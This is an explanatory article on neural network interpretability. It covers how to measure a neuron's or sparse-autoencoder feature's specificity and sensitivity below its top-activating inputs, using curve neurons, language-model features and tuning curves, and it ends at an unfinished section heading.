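# Measuring how far a neuron's learned feature extends beyond its top-activating inputs

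## Why do a neuron's strongest inputs not show everything it responds to?

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a unit that takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out one number, its activation, for each input. It multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and adds a constant. The result is the pre-activation, z(x) for an input x. In many networks the pre-activation then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

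a(x) = max(0, z(x))

A neuron fires on an input x when its activation a(x) is above zero. When a(x) is zero, only the pre-activation shows whether the neuron came close to firing.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers commonly run the network over a large dataset, look at the inputs that activate the neuron most, and name the neuron after what those inputs have in common. Feature visualization, a related method, needs no dataset and instead optimizes an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Both methods show only the peak of the neuron's response, so they miss inputs that activate it to a tenth of its maximum and inputs that don't activate it at all.

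Some neurons have no single theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. To get less polysemantic units, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few of its many parts at a time. Each part corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, called an SAE feature. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. People also name features largely by reading examples that activate them, so features have the same naming problem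 as neurons.

### Names that are too narrow or too broad

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to curves at one particular orientation. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, because a clock face is a large, clean curve. The neuron also responds very strongly to a plain drawn arc, so "clock neuron" would be too narrow a name, though a person who saw only those photographs could reasonably choose it.

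The opposite mistake, choosing a label that is too broad, is harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot neuron's top-activating inputs are all requests for help with a crime, and someone labels the neuron "harmful requests". Every input on the list fits the label, but the list includes only inputs that activated the neuron strongly, so it leaves out any harmful requests that didn't activate it. The neuron may respond only to requests about weapons, or only to bluntly worded ones.

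In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for single SAE features that could tell prompts with harmful intent from harmless ones. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and can use all of the model's activations at a given layer. The probe was nearly perfect. Single features did much worse, and it took about 20 together to fit even the training examples. After the team finetuned the SAEs on chat data, the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. These results combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how many harmful prompts a given feature missed. They are still a good reason not to assume that one feature captures the whole concept.

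Language models that name neurons make the same mistake as people and describe them too broadly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain neurons in a smaller model. One neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still scored highly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and add that the problem gets worse as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grow, because their features become rarer and more specific.

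Showing the describer weaker examples as well as the strongest does not seem to guarantee an accurate description of a feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model snippets from every level of a feature's activation, plus some on which the feature did not activate. In an informal check on a subset of features, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues had language models turn the resulting descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns that a program can match exactly) and compared the matches with the feature's actual activations. Roughly half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

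Their example is a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset, the description "fires on Tom" fits every example and passes any test drawn from the same dataset. The error would show only on an input where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Two conditional probabilities keep these mistakes apart. Let C stand for "the concept is present in the input". Then

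specificity = P(C | a > 0)

sensitivity = P(a > 0 | C)

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the neuron fires, and sensitivity is how often the neuron fires when the concept is present. The counts below are invented, based on 1,000 prompts for the chatbot neuron, 100 of them harmful, and 1,000 images for the curve neuron, 20 of them showing a clock.

| Name given to the neuron | Concept present, fires | Concept present, silent | Concept absent, fires | Concept absent, silent | Specificity | Sensitivity |
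|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful request" | 19 | 81 | 1 | 899 | 19/20 = 95% | 19/100 = 19% |
| "Clock" | 19 | 1 | 91 | 889 | 19/110 = 17% | 19/20 = 95% |

The chatbot neuron almost never fires on a harmless prompt, but it also fails to fire on 81 of the 100 harmful ones. The curve neuron fires on nearly every clock, but 91 of the 110 images that activate it contain no clock. Both scores depend on the name given to the neuron, with sensitivity falling if the name is too broad and specificity falling if it is too narrow. Renaming the curve neuron "curve at this orientation" raises its specificity, because most of those 91 images then match the name. The mix of inputs also matters, since high specificity is harder to reach when the concept is rare.

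A list of top-activating inputs gives evidence only about specificity, and only at activations near the maximum. It shows P(C | a ≥ t), the probability that the concept C is present when the activation a is at or above a threshold t, for some t close to the maximum. Bricken and colleagues measured how specificity changes with activation for an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Across all the tokens on which the feature fired, 81% were Arabic. The feature is still very specific, since Arabic accounts for just 0.13% of the training data.

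In random samples of text, the Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Ranking inputs by activation would not have revealed these misses. Bricken and colleagues could find them because Arabic has its own block of character codes, which let them identify Arabic tokens without relying on the feature. They say they picked such features for ease of analysis. No comparable test is available for a concept like "text about fantasy games".

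In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a feature that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. In one of their sample prompts, it fired on every such token except "short", where a feature tied to that word had taken over. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found much larger gaps in SAEs that allowed fewer than about 50 active features per token. The main features for a letter fired on only 9–70% of the tokens that start with it, and no other feature had taken over the missing tokens.

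A neuron can therefore fire on a coherent set of inputs without reliably detecting a concept, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists the two as separate criteria for calling a unit monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a demanding standard to explanations that claim both. The neuron should fire on all inputs that refer to the concept (perfect sensitivity) and on no others (perfect specificity). By that standard, even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

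Specificity as defined above is also called precision, and sensitivity is also called recall. But Gao and colleagues, like Dugan and colleagues, swap the two terms because they score the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, rather than scoring the neuron. By their definitions, the name "harmful request" in the table has a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%. When they write that explanations have good recall and poor precision, they mean high specificity and low sensitivity in the terms used here.

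Statisticians use "specificity" to mean the share of inputs lacking the concept on which a detector does not fire, and Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in their evaluation of SAEs. The clock neuron would score 889/980, or 91%, on that measure, compared with 17% on the measure above.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

Well before SAEs came into use, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a list of top inputs can be badly misleading when it comes from one dataset. The paper studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special marker at the start of each text, and the final layer's vector for this marker often serves as a summary of the whole text. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of that vector. No ReLU follows it, so the neuron has higher and lower values but no inactive state.

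They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and collected the highest-scoring sentences from each corpus separately. Their main example was neuron 221. Its top sentences within any one corpus seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme differed between corpora. Researchers who each used a different corpus would therefore have given the neuron different names, each with some confidence.

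To learn how common this was, they had annotators look for patterns in the top-activating sentences of 25 neurons and of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. As a control, the annotators also judged 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators reported a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the control sets. Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns, rather than the one expected if it encoded a single simple concept.

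People saw patterns in the control only 14% of the time, so the tendency to see patterns in noise can explain only a small part of the 80%. Most of the patterns really were in the sentences, but it was wrong to infer from them what the neuron responds to in general.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is annotator error. The second is that an ordinary text corpus covers a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ in kind from corpus to corpus. The third is that BERT tends to place similar sentences near each other, so the few at the far end of almost any direction may resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything. This would explain why the illusion also appeared for random directions. Their remedy was to test any hypothesis about a neuron on several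 datasets.

The figures do not apply to other models, because they come from 25 coordinates of one model's output. These coordinates have no cut-off, unlike ReLU neurons and SAE features, which output zero on most inputs. The method has the same flaw in any model, however, since a ranking by activation can only include inputs that are in the dataset.

### Four claims about a neuron

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and people who disagree about such a sentence are often defending and attacking different ones. The researchers who studied the curve neurons of InceptionV1 in 2020 pulled four claims apart:

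- **Causality:** the neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to a confound, some other attribute that tends to occur with curves.
- **Generality:** it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their color, brightness or texture and over a broad range of radii.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic.
- **Family:** the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

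Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. Feature visualization helps with causality because it builds an image from scratch to excite the neuron. If the result is a curve, it can't be explained by the clocks in a photo collection. The method helps much less with generality, because a neuron that responded only to thick, high-contrast curves of one size could produce the same image.

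Generality also comes in degrees and must be stated separately for each property of the input. A neuron's response is invariant to a property if changing that property leaves the response unchanged, and tolerant if the response weakens but does not disappear. The curve neurons are nearly invariant to color and brightness, tolerate a wide range of radii, and stop firing as a curve turns away from their preferred orientation. Each one therefore does not fire on most curves, so its sensitivity to "curves" in general is low. This does not count against its generality, because an accurate description of its feature includes the orientation, and other neurons in the family respond to curves at other orientations.

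Bricken and colleagues applied three of the claims (causality, generality and purity) to language models by requiring that a description of when a feature fires hold up on a diverse dataset. That dataset may include artificial examples, or examples unlike the training data, that a researcher makes up to test the description. How far a feature extends beyond its top-activating inputs is a question of generality, and the evidence for generality has to come from inputs chosen for a reason other than their high activation.

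## What does a neuron respond to below its strongest activations?

A list of top-activating inputs shows only a small part of what makes a neuron fire. The most direct way to examine the rest is to sample inputs at random from every activation level and check whether each one matches the neuron's supposed feature. The share that match at each level measures the neuron's specificity at that level. Two neurons with identical top-activating inputs can differ widely in specificity at lower levels, because one may respond to the same concept down to zero while the other starts responding to something else when its activation falls to half its maximum.

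### Sampling by activation level

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network over a large dataset and record every activation, including the zeros. For a ReLU neuron, record the pre-activations too.
2. Divide the range of activations into bins.
3. Draw the same number of inputs at random from each bin.
4. Label each input without seeing its activation, then compare the labels with the activations.

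The third step is necessary because strong activations are rare, and a random sample of a thousand inputs might include none of them. Taking equal numbers from each bin solves this but overrepresents strong activations, so researchers have to weight each bin by how common its activations are to get a figure for the whole dataset. The fourth step guards against bias from expectation, because someone who knows that an image strongly activated a supposed curve neuron will look harder for a curve in it.

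A problem with wide bins is that most of their inputs sit near the lower edge, because weaker activations are usually more common than stronger ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar effect in the common practice of showing inputs whose activations exceed a threshold. When high activations are rare, many of these inputs only just pass the threshold, so moving it slightly can replace many of the examples and make the feature seem to mean something else.

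### Curve neuron 3b:379

"Curve Detectors" (2020) applied this procedure to neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, one of the network's curve neurons. The neuron fired in 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Its average pre-activation was about −200, so a typical image left it well short of firing. Among the positive activations, frequency fell exponentially, so each equal step up in activation divided the number of cases by the same factor.

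Random images from across the range showed a gradual change. The strongest activations came from curves much like the one that feature visualization produces for this neuron. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves that were too flat, slightly turned or flawed in some other way. Around zero, most images had straight lines or no arc at all, although a few contained curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative pre-activations came from curves turned even further away. The ReLU hides the difference between an image without a curve and one with a curve that strongly inhibits the neuron, because it outputs zero for both.

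One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images came in equal numbers from bins 100 units wide, and each went into one of four classes:

- Curve: an arc close to the preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar arc with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
- Unrelated: no curve.
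- Opposing curve: an arc more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The classes separated cleanly by activation, but 3b:379 also fired on many images that the labeller had put in neither of the first two classes. The researchers used attribution to trace these activations back to the parts of the image that produced them, and found faint curves in many of the images. After looking at hundreds of arcs, the labeller had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. Some of the apparent false positives were therefore labelling errors. Attribution can't show how many, because the neuron gets part of its input from curve detectors in an earlier layer, so its attributions will tend to look curved whatever the image contains.

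Labelling errors distort estimates of sensitivity far more. Ignoring weak activations, suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires strongly on 1,000 image patches, all of them curves, and is silent on 890,000 patches that contain none. If the labeller mislabels 1% of the silent patches as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves. The neuron's sensitivity would then appear to be about 10% (1,000 out of 9,900), even though it fired on every real curve. The researchers cited this kind of distortion as their reason for not publishing a precision-recall graph. They instead tested the neuron's response to curves directly, using artificial curves whose properties they knew exactly.

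### Contribution to expected value

3b:379 rarely fires, and when it does, it usually fires weakly. Its strong activations are too rare to see on a plain histogram of its activations. This raises the question of whether a neuron should be called a curve detector if it responds to clear curves only in its rarest activations.

The researchers' answer was to weight each activation by its size. A neuron's expected value is its average activation over the dataset, and each level of activation contributes its size times its probability:

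contribution of level a = a × P(a)

Consider a neuron with only three levels of activation:

| Activation | Share of inputs | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 50 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1% | 5.0 |

If the concept is present in every input at 500 and in none at 50, the neuron's specificity is only 10%, because nine out of ten inputs that make it fire lack the concept. Yet the inputs with the concept supply 5.0 of the total 9.5, or 53% of the neuron's output. Specificity is the right figure for someone who wants to treat the neuron's firing as a sign that the concept is present. The weighted figure is better for estimating how much of the neuron's output to later layers comes from the concept.

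When positive activations fall off exponentially, as they do for 3b:379, the effect of the weighting follows from a short formula. Let s be the average of the positive activations. Then

share of firing inputs above t = e^(−t/s)

share of expected value above t = (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

Activations above three times the average make up 5% of the neuron's firings but 20% of its expected value. The weaker half of firings contributes only about 15% of that value.

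To apply the measure to a labelled sample, researchers need three numbers for each bin b: the bin's share of the dataset, P(b), its average activation, ā(b), and the fraction of its sampled images that show the concept, q(b). The concept's share of the expected value is then

Σ q(b) × ā(b) × P(b) / Σ ā(b) × P(b)

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. The researchers considered this figure conservative and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare. That is plausible given the faint curves, but 45% is a large share to attribute to error and noise, and the labels came from one person looking at one neuron.

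The measure also assumes that an activation's influence is proportional to its size, which isn't always true. In networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighborhood of the image, strong activations have more influence than the measure assigns them.

### The Arabic-script feature

For Arabic script, a program can do the labelling. Bricken and colleagues gave each piece of text s a score that compares how likely it is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the dataset as a whole:

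log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

A positive score means the text is more typical of Arabic script. These scores make it possible to check specificity at every level of activation without asking anyone to judge examples. Measured this way, the share of Arabic tokens rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above 5.

At the weakest activation level, 25% of tokens are Arabic, so a name based on the strongest examples would usually be wrong there. But Arabic is still about 190 times as common at that level as in the dataset overall, so even a barely active feature carries a good deal of information about the script. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the activations by size, as for the curve neuron, most of the total came from Arabic text.

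They also computed the correlation between the feature's activation and the script score over 40 million tokens and got 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Both misses and false alarms lower a correlation. For a concept this rare, the square of the correlation is also a rough lower limit on sensitivity. If the score is treated as a simple yes or no, the feature must fire on at least about 55% (0.74²) of the tokens that count as Arabic.

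Many of the misses follow a pattern. Some are on the prefix "al-", which a second Arabic feature covers. Others occur because the model often splits a single Arabic character into two tokens. The feature then typically fires only on the last token, while a third feature fires on the first. Several features together represent Arabic script, so "Arabic script" is too broad a name for any one of them.

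The false alarms at weak activations are harder to explain. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point and looked for the feature whose activations best matched. The two features had a correlation of 0.91, but the second was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the weak responses to other text therefore seem to result from chance in a particular training run.

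Some apparent false alarms can also be errors in the test. The same team studied a feature for DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, many examples failed the automatic test, but it missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or gaps, which the feature detected. As with the faint curves, a feature can appear less specific because the labels are less sensitive than the feature.

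### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

No character code identifies text about a bridge, so researchers have to judge each example. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and one of these responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure its specificity, they had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a four-point scale:

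- 0: the feature's description has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: the description is only vaguely related, or it fits the wider context but nothing near the highlighted words.
- 2: the description is loosely related to the highlighted words or fits the context near them.
- 3: the description cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

Claude 3 Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the feature's name. Weaker activations also came from similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand. They chose this feature and three others because features with straightforward interpretations can be rated more reliably by a model. The results therefore don't show how a typical feature behaves.

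*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, interpreted the same ratings less favorably. It warned that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because this feature usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge, and its median activation was rated irrelevant. The post compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes extreme cases rather than what water usually does.

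It also criticized Anthropic's feature pages for sampling examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, which gives a sparse interval near the top as much space as a crowded one near the bottom. The post suggested printing each interval's share of all activations beside its examples. This would be easy to do and would let readers weight the examples to reflect the full dataset.

In its best-known demonstration of the feature, Anthropic held it at ten times its maximum activation, and the resulting version of Claude brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. This shows what the feature does when it is extremely active, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because weak activations could still have a different effect.

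Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The post counted the occasions on which the feature fired, while weighting them by activation measures the feature's total output. If the feature's positive activations fell off exponentially like those of 3b:379, the weaker half would supply only about 15% of that output. The median activation could then come from text unrelated to the bridge even if most of the output came from text about it. The result also depends on the feature's name, since a passage about another famous bridge doesn't fit "Golden Gate Bridge" but would fit "famous landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge".

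### Do weak activations matter?

Bricken and colleagues had already argued that interpreting large activations matters most because large activations have larger effects. The argument is strong for their model, which had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They also tested this by setting the Arabic feature to zero and measuring how the predictions changed. The feature had been helping the model predict Arabic script at two levels of activation, one about half the other, and the effect was larger at the higher level. They acknowledge that the argument rests on conjecture for deeper models.

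A commenter on the LessWrong post agreed that a feature's strongest examples should not define it, but said that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter proposed dividing the sum of the activations on text about the bridge by the sum of all the feature's activations. The curve researchers had used the same weighting by expected value.

The same commenter also gave a reason to take weak activations seriously. Suppose a later feature adds together the Golden Gate feature and a positive-sentiment feature. When the Golden Gate feature is very active, its name helps explain the later feature, but when it is only weakly active, the name may not apply and the later feature remains unexplained. Weak activations of several features might even together represent something as important as deception, though none of those features has "deception"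 in its name. The post's author suggested hiding any activation below about half the maximum, which would make displays easier to read but would also discard whatever the weak activations do.

Weak activations can have a large total effect even if each one has a smaller effect than a strong activation. In the three-level example above, each weak activation is a tenth the size of a strong one, but there are nine times as many, so together they supply 47% of the output. Their importance depends on whether they have a consistent meaning and whether removing them changes the model's behavior.

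### How meaning changes with activation level

Weak responses sometimes have a meaning of their own. Zhou and colleagues describe a feature in DINOv3, a vision model, whose strongest dataset examples suggest a tennis ball. To see what the feature responds to at other levels, they had an image generator produce pictures with progressively higher scores for it. The generator samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

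where p(x) is the probability of an image x under the generator, s(x) is the feature's score, and β controls how strongly the score steers the result. At β = 0 the generator makes ordinary images, and raising β favors images with higher scores.

Low-scoring pictures had green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. High-scoring pictures consistently showed a ball, but in more varied surroundings, so someone who looked only at those would miss the neuron's response to court-like features.

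Part of this shift may come from how Zhou and colleagues calculated the score. A feature in a vision model has an activation at every position in the image, and they combined these into one score, weighting the largest activation 30% and the average of the positive ones 70%. A weak response spread over a large court can therefore produce the same score as a stronger response to a small ball. The generator also learned from photographs, in which balls and courts often appear together. Zhou and colleagues present this single feature as an illustration, so it shows that meaning can shift with activation but not how often it does.

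Similar shifts appear in real text. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature's strongest examples were about nuclear weapons. Its examples at activations between 1.58 and 2.02 were about international conflict more broadly, including a threat from Pakistan and troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq.

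A second feature changed less neatly. At its strongest activations, it responded to the Space Shuttle. At activations between 1.94 and 2.82, it still responded to space probes, but also to Star Trek fans, the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space, and "enterprise" in the name of the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. Neither "Space Shuttle" nor the broader label "spacecraft" covers all these weaker responses. Some seem to depend on words that the Shuttle articles happen to share with other stories.

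A broader name could cover both levels of the nuclear-weapons feature, but no simple name fits both levels of the Space Shuttle feature. Kerrigan and colleagues call weak activations noisier and less important than strong ones. Their examples show the noise, but they cite earlier work by Bricken's and Templeton's teams for the lower importance, so their paper isn't independent evidence for it. They also allowed only eight features to be active on any token, which removes many weak activations, so the noise they found is in the activations that remained.

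Some features remain clear at weaker activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted SAE features into five groups by their accuracy on an interpretability test. The most interpretable group remained accurate across the whole range of activation, while accuracy in the other groups fell more sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. The top-activating inputs are therefore a fair sample of what some features respond to, but we can't tell which features those are from the inputs alone.

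### Removing the weak activations

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced every feature to be either fully on or fully off. If weak activations were just noise, this should make features cleaner with little downside. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. One ordinary transcoder feature fired inside Python documentation strings across the top 70% of its activation range, but in a wide range of non-code text across the bottom 30%.

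Quirke and colleagues trained binary transcoders, in which every activation was either 0 or 1. Their features were easier to interpret on average, but replacing the original layer with a binary transcoder harmed the language model's predictions more than replacing it with an ordinary one. The binary transcoders also developed more features that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. When the team weighted features by how often they fired, the binary ones were often less interpretable than the ordinary ones. In a single training run on a larger model, however, the binary features were more interpretable even after weighting.

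They hypothesize that the information normally stored in weak activations had moved into the frequent features. If so, the transcoder needed that information. Another possibility is that a binary feature can't express differences in degree, even for a single clear concept, and that the frequent features compensated for this. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, discarding differences in activation removed information the transcoder needed.

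Quirke and colleagues also tested whether interpretable features matter more than uninterpretable ones. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups that fired about equally often, and removed one group at a time. Removing nearly any group had the same effect on the model's predictions, and only two groups of very interpretable features had a larger effect. Apart from those two groups, low interpretability did not indicate low importance, and there is little reason to expect weak activations to differ.

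Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, make a stronger claim, that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. As in the BERT study, a "neuron" here is one coordinate of an internal vector, with no cut-off at zero. For each concept, such as news about sports, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activations on matching texts. The concept's range is then

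[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which covers almost 99% of the values if they follow a normal distribution, as they approximately did.

To test whether these ranges matter, they tried to remove a model's ability to recognize one class of text while preserving its ability to recognize the others. One method set a large share of the model's neurons to zero on every input. The other set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the target concept's range. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three models. AG News contains news articles in four classes, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia texts in 14.

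| Model and dataset | Whole neuron zeroed: target class | Whole neuron zeroed: other classes | Only the range zeroed: target class | Only the range zeroed: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DBPedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

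Both methods damaged the target class about equally. In GPT-2, limiting the change to the range left the other classes almost unharmed. In Llama, those classes still lost between 48 and 66 points, which suggests that the ranges often overlap. Haider and colleagues' measurements support this. For texts labelled by emotion, 42% of pairwise comparisons in Llama showed an overlap above 75%, and only 4% showed one below 25%. In BERT on DBPedia, 86% were below 25%. When ranges are this wide, those of two concepts with equal spread don't overlap only if their means are more than five standard deviations apart.

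The side effects are also smaller partly because zeroing a range changes fewer activations than zeroing the whole neuron. Zeroing a range would probably do less harm even if the ranges had no particular meaning. A fairer comparison would zero the same share of activations, chosen without regard to the concept.

The examples of meaning changing within a neuron are weaker evidence. For one Llama neuron, examples near the top of its science-and-technology range mixed technology with business, those near the middle were articles about computer chips, and those near the bottom included a story about genes and marathon runners. But the language model that identified these themes was given the class labels and each example's part of the range, which could have biased its descriptions. Blind labelling prevented this kind of bias in the curve study.

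Haider and colleagues' experiment on SAE features bears more directly on the dispute over weak activations. They repeated the test on DBPedia with two SAEs and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With the smaller SAE, they selected 81 of about 16,000 features for each class. Always setting these features to zero raised perplexity by 9.5, while setting them to zero only when their activations fell within the class's usual range raised it by 1.0. With the larger SAE, the increases were 6.2 and 0.3. Most of the damage to general prediction therefore came from removing activations outside the range linked to the class.

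Those activations include unusually strong ones as well as weak ones, so the result doesn't show what the weak ones do alone. But it shows that a feature can be useful to the model at activations where its usual label may not apply. Deleting a feature because of what its label describes may also remove functions the label doesn't describe.

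## How does a vision neuron's response fall off as a stimulus changes?

Researchers measure how a neuron's response falls off by changing one property of the stimulus at a time and plotting the activation against it, which gives a tuning curve. Photographs sampled from every level of activation also show what a neuron responds to, but any two photographs differ in many ways at once. If a curve neuron fires strongly on one and weakly on another, the cause could be the curve's angle, its radius, its contrast with the background or something else in the picture.

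The method comes from visual neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the cat's visual cortex respond only to edges or slits of light at a particular orientation, which differs from cell to cell. Physiologists then measured this selectivity by turning a bar or a striped pattern in small steps and counting the cell's spikes at each angle. In one typical recording, the firing rate fell to zero about 30 degrees to either side of the peak. Changing the stimulus contrast made the curve of firing rate against angle taller or shorter but left its width the same.

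### Measuring a tuning curve

For an artificial neuron, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as orientation, and a range of values for it.
2. Make a series of stimuli that differ only in that property, either by drawing them or by altering an existing image in small steps.
3. Run each stimulus through the network and record the activation. For a ReLU neuron, record the pre-activation too.
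4. Plot the activation against the property and note the peak, the width of the curve and its floor, which is the response that remains far from the peak.

One run per stimulus is enough because the network always gives the same output for the same image. A biological neuron's response varies from trial to trial, so physiologists have to average over repeats.

Many tuning curves are close to a Gaussian:

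a(θ) = A × exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here A is the maximum activation, θ₀ is the preferred orientation and σ is the standard deviation. The usual measure of width is the distance between the two points at which the response is half its maximum. For a Gaussian, as *Parsimony, exhaustivity and balanced detection in neocortex* (2014) gives it,

full width at half height = 2√(2 ln 2) × σ ≈ 2.35σ

With a standard deviation of 15 degrees, the width is about 35 degrees. A stimulus 15 degrees off the peak produces 61% of the maximum response, one 30 degrees off produces 14%, and one 45 degrees off produces 1%. Some papers report the half-width, here about 18 degrees, so widths from different papers may differ by a factor of two solely because of which measure they report.

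In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. They showed the models soft-edged patches of stripes at 36 orientations, 5 degrees apart, with five stripe spacings and four stripe positions. They studied individual coordinates of the models' internal vectors as well as SAE features. For each unit, they kept the spacing that gave the clearest orientation preference, then shuffled the orientation labels many times to check that the preference was stronger than chance would produce. Among the units that passed, half-widths were typically between 15 and 40 degrees, similar to those in the primary visual cortex.

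Two of their choices make the units look more selective than they may be in use. They choose the spacing with the clearest preference, which leaves out the spacings at which the same unit is less selective. They also measure the width from the floor of the curve, so a unit that fires at 100% of its maximum for one orientation and 80% for all the others could still have a narrow width. Determining how far the response extends therefore requires the floor as well as the width.

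A single width is also only enough to describe a response with one peak. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared units in image classifiers with neurons in a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. As a wire-like object turned in depth, most of the neurons' responses had one roughly Gaussian peak, while the network units' responses typically had several, so the width of the tallest peak would not describe the others.

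### How a threshold narrows the curve

The constant added to a ReLU neuron's weighted input sets its threshold for firing. Suppose the input g(θ) is a Gaussian with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and the neuron subtracts a threshold T:

a(θ) = max(0, g(θ) − T)

The peak activation is now 1 − T, and the activation reaches half of that where g(θ) = (1 + T)/2. The measured width is therefore

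2σ × √(2 ln(2 / (1 + T)))

| Threshold, as a share of the peak input | Full width at half height | Response 15° off the peak | Response 30° off the peak | Range in which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35° | 61% | 14% | all orientations |
| 20% | 30° | 51% | 0 | within 27° of the peak |
| 50% | 23° | 21% | 0 | within 18° of the peak |

With the highest threshold, a stimulus 20 degrees off the peak still supplies 41% of the peak input, but the activation is zero. The narrow activation curve correctly describes what the neuron passes on to later layers. The wider pre-activation curve also matters, because other parts of the image can supply the rest of the input needed to cross the threshold.

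Biological neurons show the same effect. In recordings from direction-selective cells in the retina, *Asymmetric retinal direction tuning predicts optokinetic eye movements across stimulus conditions* found that the spike threshold plays a dominant role in setting the width of the tuning curve. Extra excitation unrelated to direction can widen the tuning curve by lifting the responses to more directions above the threshold. An artificial neuron that detects curves could likewise have a different tuning width for a curve on a plain background than for the same curve in a busy photograph.

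### Rotated photographs

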